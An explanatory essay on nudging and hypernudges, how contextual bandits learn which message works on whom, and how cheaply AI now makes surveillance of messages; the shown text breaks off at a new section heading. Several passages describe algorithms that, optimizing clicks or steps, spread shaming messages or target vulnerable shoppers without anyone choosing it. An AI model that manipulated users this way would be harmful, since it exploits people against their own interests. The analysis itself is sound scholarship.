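# Nudging and manipulation at scale: what cheap surveillance and prediction can do to human behaviour

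## What is nudging, and what changes when software does it?

Nudging means changing how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without banning anything or much altering what each option costs. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word in 2008, and governments, employers and companies have since adopted the practice. Early nudges, such as a shelf layout, a form or a letter, were usually fixed and the same for everyone. Software can now record what each person does, predict what they will do next, choose a prompt to suit them, and adjust it based on their response. Critics and scholars disagree sharply about whether this is a new power over behaviour or mainly a better way of finding people who would have acted anyway.

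### Nudges and their neighbours

*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) opens with an invented example. Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias of a large city's schools, changes how the food is displayed but not the menu. Desserts come first in some schools and last in others, and either French fries or carrot sticks are at eye level. In the example, consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as 25 percent. Carolyn illustrates the book's two basic terms. Choice architecture is the setting in which people make a choice, including the order, defaults, wording and timing of the options. A choice architect is anyone who arranges that setting, even if they don't think of themselves that way, such as a doctor explaining treatments or the designer of a ballot paper. Carolyn has to arrange the food somehow, so she cannot avoid influencing the children. The book also gives a real example from Schiphol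 airport in Amsterdam, where staff etched a housefly into each urinal and found in their own trials that spillage fell by 80 percent.

The book defines a nudge as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without removing any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid, and this condition becomes a problem once software is involved.

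Persuasion gives a person reasons, which they can weigh and reject. An incentive changes what an option costs or pays, as a tax on sweets does. Coercion forces a choice through a threat that the person cannot resist. Manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's capacity to reason about the choice. The line between nudging and manipulation is contested. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes a standard scheme in bioethics under which manipulation covers everything between rational persuasion and coercion, so a nudge that offers no reasons counts as manipulation by default. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

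Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to leave people better off by their own judgment, but their definition of a nudge doesn't require this. Carolyn's friends also suggest that she arrange the food to maximise profit, or to favour whichever supplier pays the largest bribe, and either arrangement would still be a nudge. Carolyn works for a school district, so she has more reason to refuse than a shopping site would.

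### From pigeon boxes to news feeds

Efforts to shape behaviour are older than the word "nudging". The psychologist B. F. Skinner rewarded pigeons in boxes for pecking at buttons. His school, behaviourism, held that one could explain and alter conduct by controlling its consequences, without looking inside the mind. In 1996 B. J. Fogg, who later wrote *Persuasive Technology* (2003), coined the term "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies", for the study of machines designed to change attitudes or behaviour. Governments came to the idea through economics. Britain set up its Behavioural Insights Team, soon known as the Nudge Unit, inside the Cabinet Office in 2010, and the Australian state of New South Wales followed in 2012.

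Online platforms combined Skinner's constant observation, Fogg's machines and the nudge units' gentle interventions. They could also experiment on their users at a scale no government unit had. Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether the emotional tone of what they read changed what they posted. The legal scholar Karen Yeung recounts in *'Hypernudge'* (2016) that the study caused an outcry when it was published in 2014, and that the company's chief technology officer later admitted to mishandling it.

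### The hypernudge

Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudging that runs on live personal data. She concentrates on systems that leave the decision to the person but arrange the information around it, and sets aside those that make the decision themselves, such as software that automatically refuses a loan. Her central contrast is between a speed hump and the navigation function in Google Maps, neither of which forces a driver to do anything. The hump is the same for every vehicle, so it slows an ambulance as well as a speeding teenager, and it stays the same however drivers react to it. Google Maps tracks the car's position and the traffic, and if the driver ignores a suggested turn, it works out a new route from the car's new position.

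Yeung explains the difference using control theory, in which a system needs a way to gather information, a standard or target, and a way to change behaviour to meet it. The builder of a speed hump sets the target once. In a hypernudge, all three parts run continuously in a feedback loop, as the system observes a person, predicts, acts, observes the response and updates itself. The system uses the data to reshape that person's options. The company can also store the data and use them for other purposes, and it can pool them with everyone else's to find trends that change what each user sees next.

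The map example is benign because the driver chose the destination. The company behind a search engine or a shop has its own aims, and Yeung argues that Google's results steer clicks in ways that raise the value of its advertising. She also points out that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while one change at Facebook can affect millions of users at once. She concludes that hypernudges are extremely powerful. Her argument establishes that such systems adjust quickly and reach many people, but only measurement can show how much each adjustment influences a person.

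Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, argues that tailoring alone is not new to behavioural science. Mills cites a programme that texted American high-school students about their applications for student aid, with wording that depended on how far each student had got. It needed only a short script and a texting system that school districts already had, and the messages changed on a fixed schedule. Mills sees rapid change driven by feedback from many sources as the new part, and so defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". By this definition, a hypernudge is an arrangement of ordinary nudges rather than a special, stronger kind of nudge.

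This sounds like a quibble but has a real consequence. A driver who takes a hump at speed pays once, with a jolt, and is done with it. A driver who ignores the navigation app gets another instruction, and then another, until he complies or switches it off. Mills calls the accumulated cost the burden of avoidance. In a social network it is heavier still, because the only complete way out is to leave the network, and with it the friends who are there. Every prompt in the series may be trivial to refuse while the series as a whole is not. A hypernudge can therefore consist entirely of nudges and still fail Thaler and Sunstein's own test, that avoidance be easy and cheap. (Mills doubts that even the speed hump passes it, since ignoring one can damage the car.)

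### Behaviour for sale, or a sales pitch?

Shoshana Zuboff, who met Skinner as a graduate student at Harvard in the 1970s, makes the much larger claim that the business model she calls surveillance capitalism tends towards modifying people's behaviour for profit (Zuboff, 2020). In her account, companies record people's experience and use some of the data to improve their services. They feed the rest, the "behavioral surplus", into machine-learning systems that predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to business customers. The first such prediction to succeed worldwide was Google's clickthrough rate, an estimate of how likely users are to click on an advertisement. Competition then pushes companies to gather more data, and more varied data, including people's gait, voice and search for a parking space. Eventually it pushes them to intervene, because their predictions are most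 reliable when they have helped to bring the behaviour about.

The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm but rejects her explanation. In his newsletter Pluralistic (2020), he replied that she gives the companies far too much credit, and that he does not believe they have built a "mind-control ray" out of data. He argues that their power comes from monopoly, and that people believe a dominant search engine's wrong answers because they don't habitually look anywhere else. In a 2021 post, he took up the scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and only changes the verdict from good to bad. Doctorow wrote that the fear of an unstoppable data advantage is "just Google's own sales-patter, flipped on its head".

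Doctorow has evidence for a more ordinary explanation. Advertisers value location data, but a café owner who will pay to reach someone around the corner loses interest once that person has walked on. Google's Project Bernanke, revealed by a badly redacted court filing, used recent auction data to help bids placed through Google win. The gain for 2013 was $230 million, according to internal presentations, and Google could make that money without changing any consumer's mind. In another post on Pluralistic, Doctorow accepts that technology companies are very good at finding people, such as those who have just read fridge reviews. An advertisement shown only to those readers can be followed by many sales without persuading anyone.

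The sceptics show that the industry's claims about itself are poor evidence, but not that it has no influence. Doctorow's remark that everyone who has claimed to control minds was lying rules out mind control, but a company can make a lot of money by shifting a small share of choices. He also thinks the data can do harm. More recently, on Pluralistic, he describes fast-food chains that learn when customers have just been paid and add a dollar to the price of breakfast. The security expert Bruce Schneier, commenting on the dispute in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), thought that both surveillance and monopoly were to blame.

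How much control personal data give over behaviour matters for policy. If they give little, breaking up a large platform removes most of the problem, but if they give a lot, a break-up passes that control to several new owners.

The claim that software controls people contains at least five smaller claims. These need to be tested separately, because any one of them could be false while the others are true.

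- Watching is cheap, so that a company or a state can record enough about enough people at a price it will pay. Often the data arrive as a by-product. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December conversations with its AI assistant would help to determine the advertisements and recommendations people see, Fortune (2025) reported.
- Prediction is accurate, meaning that the records reveal what a particular person will do better than a guess from age, address or the general average would.
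- The nudge works. The person sees it and attends to it (researchers call this exposure) and then acts differently from how he or she would otherwise have acted.
- The effect lasts after the prompt stops, or after people have grown used to it.
- The target cannot escape, because ignoring the system or leaving it costs too much. Meta offered no opt-out short of not using the assistant.

Doctorow accepts that surveillance is cheap and, in his discussion of lock-in, much of the claim that people cannot easily leave. He mainly disputes the claim that nudges work. The five claims also support one another. An effect that fades within a day still matters if the system can repeat the prompt every morning to someone who cannot easily leave. A weak effect can also be useful to the sender at scale. If a message changes the behaviour of one person in a thousand, sending it to ten million people changes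 the behaviour of ten thousand. That would interest any advertiser or political campaign, though it is far from control over any one recipient.

### Reading the evidence

Much of the evidence on whether nudges work comes from experiments. Suppose Carolyn wants to know whether putting fruit first makes children take more of it. Comparing schools that already put fruit first with schools that do not could mislead her, because the two groups may serve different families. In a randomised trial, she tosses a coin for each school to decide whether to move the fruit to the front or leave the counter as it is. With enough schools, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the display, so if the difference in how much fruit children take is too large for chance to explain, she can attribute it to the display.

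That difference is the treatment effect, the change an intervention makes to what people would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe the same child both with and without the new display, so the tails schools are used to estimate what would have happened without it. The fridge advertisement shows why a comparison group is needed. Suppose 10 percent of the people who see it buy a fridge within a month. If 9.5 percent of similar people, randomly assigned to see no advertisement, also buy one, the treatment effect is only half a percentage point. The effect is usually an average, so it can hide people who responded in the opposite way to the one intended. Mills mentions a message designed to encourage saving that a minority took as permission to spend more now.

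A percentage point is the unit for differences between percentages. If 17 percent of children take fruit at the ordinary counters and 19 percent at the rearranged ones, the rise is two percentage points, or about 12 percent of the original figure. Anyone promoting the idea will prefer to quote the 12 percent. Doctorow quotes an estimate that if one fake news article persuaded as well as one televised campaign advertisement, the articles in the researchers' database would have shifted vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption about persuasiveness.

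Studies measure different things (grams of fruit, units of electricity, money saved), so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect, written *d*. This is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of the outcome:

*d* = (average with the nudge − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ from one another. If children eat 80 grams of fruit on average with a standard deviation of 40, and the new display raises the average to 88, then *d* is 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2. If the data follow a bell curve, the average child at a rearranged counter eats more fruit than about 58 percent of the children at ordinary counters, compared with 50 percent if the display had no effect. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels don't take cost into account, and a small effect may be worth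 having if it costs almost nothing.

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. If a hundred teams test a nudge that has no effect, about five will find an apparent effect by chance at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If some of those five publish and the other teams don't, readers see only successes. Publication bias also inflates effects that do exist, because a small trial of a weak nudge tends to reach the threshold only when chance has exaggerated the result. Statisticians can estimate the distortion from the pattern of published results, but a cleaner method is to find an organisation that recorded every trial it ran and include them all.

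## How does a system learn which nudge works on whom?

A randomised trial such as Carolyn's shows whether a nudge works on average. An exercise app has to choose what message to send each user every morning, and when. The usual solution is to keep experimenting for as long as the app runs, and to send each user more of the messages that have worked on similar people. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tried this in 2024 on users of its Fitbit activity tracker. The researchers enrolled 13,463 American adults who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. For 60 days, a learning algorithm chose a daily nudge for about a quarter of them. The others got a random nudge, a nudge chosen by a fixed rule based on their survey answers, or none.

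### One turn of the loop

The Fitbit feedback loop ran once a day. The wristband counted steps, while the app logged which nudges each person received and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down they gave. At midnight the software began turning these records into a profile, a list of numbers describing one person on one day. Some stayed fixed for the whole trial, such as age and the answers to a survey about what kept the person from exercising. Others changed every night, such as the average step count over the past week and whether it was rising or falling.

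A statistical model used the profile to predict how the person would respond to each of 12 options, which combined six themes (such as planning or the benefits of exercise) with two delivery times, 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. The software made its choice by 5 a.m., on most days picking the option with the highest prediction. The app then drew a random message from that theme, so that people would not keep seeing the same words, and showed it as a notification that the user could dismiss.

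The app counted each person's steps over the 24 hours after the nudge and compared them with that person's average from the month before the trial, matching weekdays with weekdays and weekends with weekends. The percentage change is the reward, which the algorithm tries to maximize. Someone who usually walks 4,000 steps on a Tuesday and now walks 4,400 produces a reward of 10 percent, and so does someone who goes from 7,000 to 7,700. The app then added the reward to the history that the model used for its predictions in the next night's run.

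Over the 60 days, the algorithm went from sending more messages about benefits and planning towards sending more about people's ability to exercise. Compared with no nudges, its messages added about 300 steps a day in the first month and about 200 in the second. By the second month, its advantage over randomly chosen messages was small enough to be due to chance.

A system should keep updating because people's responses to a nudge can change. Hrnjic and Tomczak (2019), in *Machine learning and behavioral economics for personalized choice architecture*, point out that an incentive to lose weight may have little effect on someone who has already lost weight because of it. They also describe "nudge creep", in which people notice they are being nudged and adjust their behaviour until the nudge stops working.

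### The contextual bandit

A system can learn which nudge works on whom by using an algorithm called a contextual bandit. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while paying for every pull. In the contextual version, the best machine depends on the situation, which here means the user's profile. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes using one to pick stories for Yahoo's front page. In each round, the algorithm observes the user and the available options, then picks an option. It observes the payoff of that option only, and uses it to adjust its later picks.

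In its simplest form, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and corrects it after every try:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (latest reward − old estimate)

Suppose the app has sent an afternoon planning message nine times to one type of user, with an average reward of 4 percent, and the tenth try brings 14 percent. If the step size is one divided by the number of tries, the new estimate is 4 + (14 − 4) ÷ 10, or 5 percent, which is the average of all ten. A fixed step size of 0.2 would move the estimate to 6 percent. Fixed steps give recent results more weight, which helps when people's habits change. The Fitbit system replaced the table of averages with decision trees, which split people into groups by their characteristics, so that one person's result could inform predictions for similar people.

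An algorithm that always picked the option with the best estimate would often get stuck. If the planning message happened to go out on a few rainy days, its estimate would drop, the app would stop sending it, and no later result could correct the estimate. The algorithm therefore has to divide its choices between exploiting the option that looks best and exploring the others. The Fitbit system used the epsilon-greedy rule. It followed the model's recommendation with a probability of 0.7 or 0.8 and otherwise drew at random from all 12 options. It explored more when several versions of the model disagreed. At the 0.7 setting, the recommended option went out 72.5 percent of the time, because the random draw sometimes landed on it too, and each of the other 11 went out 2.5 percent of the time.

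Exploring means sending people some messages that are predicted to work less well. The total shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, is called regret. Li and colleagues reduced it with an algorithm that adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimate and picks the option with the highest total. A story that few people have seen has a wide margin, which makes the algorithm more likely to show it, and the margin narrows as results come in. On a record of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, this brought 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored who the reader was. Exploration affects users too, and Mills counts being experimented on among the burdens that hypernudges impose.

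The system learns little about any one person. Over 60 days, an option with a 2.5 percent chance each day reaches a given user one or two times. That is too few tries to tell which message suits that user best, especially since the days also differ in weather and workload. The system can learn only by pooling up to about 200,000 nudges across the 3,403 people in its group. The most important inputs to the Fitbit model were how much people walked before the trial, their weight, their age and the previous day's steps, so a "personalised" nudge of this sort is chosen for people with similar records.

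New users have no record, so some designers start by nudging them at random. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial with 150 heart patients, about half of whom will get nudges from a learning algorithm. After patients have worn a tracker for at least seven days, a coin toss will decide whether each activity suggestion goes out during the next week. The learning algorithm will then take over.

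### Who will act, and who will change

A reward measures what people did after a nudge, which can be a poor guide to what the nudge changed. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports on a system that sent daily nudges for 12 weeks to 84,764 randomly selected users of a health app. Users who opened at least three nudges averaged 4,445 steps a day, 78 percent more than the 2,491 averaged by those who opened none. But the whole nudged group walked only 6 percent more than users who received no nudges. Much of the 78 percent gap probably arises because active people are more likely to open messages about activity.

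A shop can make the same mistake with its fridge advertisement. Suppose half of the people who have just read fridge reviews will buy a fridge whether or not they see the advertisement. Among people with an old, noisy fridge, seeing it raises the share who buy from 5 percent to 8 percent. If the shop shows the advertisement to a thousand people in each group, 500 review readers will buy, none of them because of the advertisement, and 80 owners of noisy fridges will buy, 30 of them because of it. A system rewarded for sales that follow an advertisement will spend the whole budget on the review readers, and its reports will show a high sales rate.

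*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reanalysed a 2017 experiment at the City University of New York, which sent text and email reminders to a random half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent. The researchers then asked which students the university should have chosen if it could have reminded only half of them.

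Reminding the half of students least likely to file would have raised the filing rate only from 36.5 percent to about 38.5 percent, while reminding a randomly chosen half would have raised it to about 40 percent. The students least likely to file seem to need the help most, and any organisation with past records can predict who they are without running an experiment. When the researchers instead ranked students by the estimated effect of a reminder on people with their characteristics, the rate rose to 41.2 percent, which is 68 percent of the gain from reminding everybody. Earlier work on customer retention, which they cite, also found that aiming offers at the customers most likely to leave does worse than aiming at those whom an offer would change.

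The probable reason is that students who are very unlikely to file are also hard to move with a text message. Suppose a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by 1.35. A student with a 50 percent chance of filing rises to about 57 percent, one with a 5 percent chance to less than 7 percent, and one with a 95 percent chance to just over 96 percent. The reminder has the largest effect on students in the middle, who nearly act on their own. A simple model built on this assumption did better than the more elaborate one and achieved about 75 percent of the full gain with half the reminders. The pattern might well differ for other nudges, and without an experiment the university could not have known whether to favour the likely filers or the unlikely ones.

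Athey and colleagues could evaluate these policies from the old data, without anyone carrying them out, because the reminders had been assigned at random. Under any rule for choosing students, some had by chance received exactly what the rule would have given them, and their results, properly weighted, show how the rule would have performed. The random choices a bandit makes while exploring can be used in the same way, and Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on recorded random traffic.

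A bandit can credit a nudge for behaviour that would have happened anyway, and the size of this error depends on the options it compares. When it picks one of several messages for the same person, that person's habits affect every option equally, so they don't distort the comparison. Habits matter much more when it decides which people should get the only advertisement in the budget, because it may pick those who would have acted without it. The fix is to make sending nothing one of the options, as Hrnjic and Tomczak do in their formal statement of the problem. The Fitbit algorithm didn't have that option. It could learn that an afternoon message worked better than a morning one, but finding out whether the messages were worth sending required a separate group that got no nudges.

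### What sorting people is worth

Tailoring helps when the right message does much more for a person than the wrong one and the system can tell which message works on whom. Suppose message X raises the chance of exercising by 4 percentage points for half the population and does nothing for the rest, while message Y raises it by 4 points for the other half only. Sending either message to everybody gains 2 points on average. A system that sorted people perfectly would gain 4 points. If it sorts each person correctly with probability *p*, the average gain is 4*p* points, so 70 percent accuracy gives 2.8 points. An accuracy of 50 percent, which a coin toss would achieve, gives 2 points, the same as sending everybody one message.

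So a system that is right seven times in ten beats the untailored message by 0.8 points, which is 40 percent of the most that tailoring could add. The general formula, when the two groups are equally large, is

gain from tailoring = (*p* − ½) × (effect of the right message − effect of the wrong one)

If the right message adds 4 points and the wrong one adds 3, a system that picks the right message for 70 percent of people gains only 0.2 points over sending everyone the same message, assuming that message is right for half of them. If the wrong message instead lowers the result by a point, the same accuracy gains a full point. Better data can improve accuracy, but they can't widen the gap between the two messages' effects, which depends on whether people really differ in what moves them.

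The equal halves in this example also make the system look better than it would with an uneven split. If X suits 80 percent of people, sending X to everybody gains 3.2 points, while a system that sorts with 70 percent accuracy still gains only 2.8. Hrnjic and Tomczak warn that inaccurate models can assign the wrong nudges to large numbers of people, especially soon after launch. They suggest a cut-off, so that the system sends nothing when none of its predictions is good enough.

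### Why scale matters

A system can keep only the improvements that it can detect. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives a common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

*n* = 16 × variance ÷ (effect)²

The number of people a trial needs in each group is about 16 times the variance of the outcome, divided by the square of the effect's size. This gives a real effect of that size roughly an 80 percent chance of passing the usual test for statistical significance. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) found that nudges by two American government units raised the behaviour they aimed at by 1.4 percentage points on average, from a base of about 17 percent. Detecting that rise takes 16 × 0.17 ×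 0.83 ÷ 0.014², or about 11,500 people in each group.

An effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people to detect, about 1.15 million per group, because the formula squares the effect. The median group had 10,006 people in the government trials and 484 in the nudge trials from academic journals that DellaVigna and Linos used for comparison. A group of 484 is too small to reliably detect an effect under 6.3 points. Most researchers therefore cannot detect a gain of 0.14 points, and neither can a town council or a small shop, but a company with ten million users can detect it in a single test.

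According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, most of which last from three days to three months. Users don't notice a change that adds a tenth of a point. But a company that finds and keeps dozens of such changes may end up with a noticeably different product, although the combined gain rarely equals the sum of the small ones. Chance will also make about 250 of every 10,000 useless changes tested look like gains.

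Even very large companies run short of users for their experiments. *SQR* (2018) reports that 60 percent of experiments at LinkedIn affected fewer than a tenth of active users. If a feature reaches one million of a platform's ten million users, an experiment with two groups of 500,000 can detect a change of about 0.2 percentage points from a 17 percent base. With all ten million users, it could detect a change of about 0.07 points. Finding out who responds to which nudge takes even more people. Showing that a nudge works 1.4 points better on one half of the population than on the other takes some 46,000 people per group, four times as many as showing a 1.4-point effect overall. With 25,167 students, Athey and colleagues found clear differences between broad groups, but their estimates for narrower types of student were noisy.

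### What the operator counts

The mathematics is the same whatever the reward measures, so whoever defines the reward makes the important decision. In the Fitbit trial, Google's researchers chose steps. An advertiser might choose purchases, and a video service might choose minutes watched. The user has no say in this unless the operator decides that the user's own goal should count.

The reward is usually a stand-in for something the operator cares about more. Li and colleagues begin by discussing how to satisfy readers in the long run, but their payoff is 1 if the reader clicks on the story and 0 otherwise. A bandit needs a result for every choice, soon enough to use in the next one. A click arrives within seconds, while a reader who feels better informed, or who cancels a subscription next spring, produces no usable signal today. Revenue is also a poor signal because it varies so much from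 person to person that, according to the LinkedIn paper, tests on it need many more users. By the formula above, a measure with ten times the variance takes ten times the people. Clicks and time spent are plentiful and quick to measure, so they become the objective even at companies where nobody would defend them as the purpose of the business.

Harmful tactics can then spread without anyone choosing them. Suppose the staff of an exercise app write 200 messages, one of which tells users that everyone in their group has walked today except them. It raises the next day's steps by 3 percent more than any other message, but over the following month it leads one user in a hundred to stop wearing the wristband. The algorithm's reward covers only the first 24 hours, so it misses this loss. The users who quit also disappear from the data, so the average doesn't fall unless an engineer has decided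 to count missing days as failures. The algorithm therefore sends the message more and more. The writer contributed one message, the engineer chose steps as the measure, and the manager saw a rising graph, but none of them decided to shame users.

The same process can find vulnerable people. An algorithm that chooses whom to prompt can target compulsive shoppers without having them labelled, as long as some pattern, such as late-night visits and frequent returns, goes with a strong response to discount offers. Over longer periods, the process may also change what people want.

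The Fitbit trial had a mild mismatch between what the algorithm was rewarded for and what users liked. Participants could rate each nudge, and they particularly disliked messages about their physical surroundings, some of which wrongly assumed that they had pavements or stairs nearby. The algorithm received these ratings as part of the profile, but they were not among the model's most important inputs, and only steps counted towards the reward. It would therefore have favoured an unpopular message that raised steps. In practice, the messages about ability that it came to favour were also among the best liked.

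People had at least read all of those messages, and behavioural scientists had checked the ones drafted by language models. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a system in which a bandit picks the type of message and a language model writes the words, to avoid the small, fixed menus of most bandit systems. But a fixed menu also makes it possible to review every message before anyone receives it, so an operator that gives up the menu has to find another way to check.

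Operators can design the reward to penalize some harms. If an engineer subtracts points whenever a user deletes the app, the algorithm will move away from messages that lead people to delete it. But a message that shames users would still lose no points if they keep the app.

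## How cheap, and how accurate, have monitoring and prediction become?

A feedback loop needs a steady record of what each person does, and for most of history an organisation had to pay people to make one. In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito argued that cost used to protect privacy better than the law did, because hardly any suspect was worth paying a team of agents to follow for a month. He joked that the same surveillance in the eighteenth century would have required a very tiny constable hiding in the suspect's coach. Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates the costs.

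Following a car unnoticed takes about five vehicles, one for each direction the suspect might turn and one to move ahead if the suspect does something unexpected. An FBI agent costs about $50 an hour and a car about $5, so the tail costs $275 an hour. The other methods were cheaper:

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-car covert tail | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
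| Radio beeper and one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Police used to hide a beeper, a type of radio transmitter, in a suspect's car or belongings. This cut the surveillance team from five agents to two, but those two still had to drive behind the suspect the whole time. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, plus a service fee of about $40 a month, so each extra week of tracking costs almost nothing. If police use phone companies' data instead, they don't need to visit the car at all.

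These prices date from 2009 to 2013 and leave out equipment and the time agents spend going through the data. Leaving out that time mattered in 2014, when somebody still had to look at a month of one person's movements, but software can now do much of that work.

### The price of watching, listening and reading

Google charges $0.002 per minute of image or video input to one of its live models. At that rate, processing one camera's footage around the clock would cost about $1,050 a year, plus any charge for the model's written output. The camera can cost more. Flock Safety, which supplies number-plate cameras to American police, has charged around $3,000 a year for each one.

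OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists speech transcription at 0.3 to 0.6 cents a minute, so transcribing an hour of conversation a day costs about $66 a year at the lower price. Brokers sell location data in bulk. In 2022 a reporter for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, paid one just over $160 for a week of data on visits to more than 600 Planned Parenthood clinics. The data described visitors in groups, not by name, but showed roughly where they came from and how long they stayed.

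Text is far cheaper to process than sound or video. Companies that run language models charge by the token, a word or fragment of one, and a message of twenty-odd words comes to about 30 tokens. Someone who sends and receives a hundred such messages a day produces 100 × 30 × 365, or about 1.1 million tokens a year. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model. At that price, processing a year of one person's messages costs about 11 cents, and processing ten million people's costs about $1.1 million. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 55 hours to read one person's messages for the year, so reading ten million people's would take about 270,000 full-time readers.

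Having the model write notes on what it reads adds a little to the bill. Suppose it gets 1,000 tokens of instructions with each day's messages and writes a 200-token note about the person, at $0.50 per million tokens of output. The instructions and the notes each add just under 4 cents per person a year, which brings the total for ten million people to about $1.8 million. Rereading old messages would cost much more. If the model went back every evening over everything a person had written since January, it would read about 200 million tokens per person in a year, at a cost of $20 per person, or $200 million in all. An operator would therefore keep the notes and not reread the old messages. A single reading with a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, would cost about $110 million at $10 per million tokens.

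Prices for cheap models have been falling quickly. In July 2026, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI cut its price by about 80 percent, to 20 cents per million tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on the company at the time. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* names classifying customer interactions as a job that could now be economical to run broadly. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so an operator can also run them on its own machines, without a supplier who might object to the use.

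Governments have started to use software in this way. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department had launched "Catch and Revoke", a programme that uses AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian discusses the programme in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025).

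For a state looking for a few people, though, reading messages costs less than checking the results. Suppose it scans the messages of ten million people to find 1,000 who are planning a rare crime, and its software catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everybody else. It will flag 990 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is planning the crime. If an agent paid $50 an hour spends one hour on each, the checking costs about $5 million, more than four times the cost of the reading. An advertiser can skip the checking, because a message sent to the wrong person costs it almost nothing.

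The example also assumes that the operator already has the messages. A company that can read its users' messages does, but anyone else must buy them, obtain a court order or break in. If the service uses end-to-end encryption, even the company carrying the messages cannot read them. Cheaper processing therefore mostly helps those who already hold the data, since lawful access has not become cheaper in the same way.

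### Agents that users connect themselves

Companies have usually had to piece together a person's messages, purchases and appointments from several sources. A personal agent, which is software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, receives this information because the user connects the accounts. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported that month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts without waiting for a request. Meta has a competing agent called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

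An agent with access to a user's inbox and calendar has richer data than a browsing history. The inbox contains receipts, bookings and letters from the clinic, and the calendar contains future plans. Requests to the agent also often state the user's intentions. Someone who asks for help finding a smaller flat reveals a planned move, and perhaps a separation, weeks before any change of address. The agent also makes suggestions and detects whether the user follows them, so its operator has access to the whole feedback loop.

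What the operator may do with all this depends on its terms, and OpenAI's rules for connecting ChatGPT to other apps are one example. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, ChatGPT can take what it needs for a request from a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive account. If the user has switched on Memory, which carries information between conversations, OpenAI may also use eligible information from those accounts to personalise ChatGPT. Google's rules on the use of its data set further limits. According to other OpenAI help pages, ChatGPT can use connected information to suggest prompts before the user has asked for anything. OpenAI does not train its models on data from business and educational workspaces by default, while for personal plans it offers a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Under OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, data from connected services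 is part of the content that OpenAI collects from users.

Google makes a similar distinction by price, using what developers send through the free tier of its model service to improve its products but not what they send through the paid tier. In 2025, Meta decided to let conversations with its AI assistant shape advertising. That decision concerned what people say to the assistant, not what is in a connected inbox, so it does not settle how Meta will treat Muse. But it does show that the company has a commercial use for such data.

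An agent also collects information about people who never signed up for it, since most of the messages in an inbox come from someone else. The user can't consent on their behalf. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, written about an earlier OpenAI agent, asked what happens to the data of the user's family and employer once the agent can read the user's email and calendar.

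### What it costs to persuade someone

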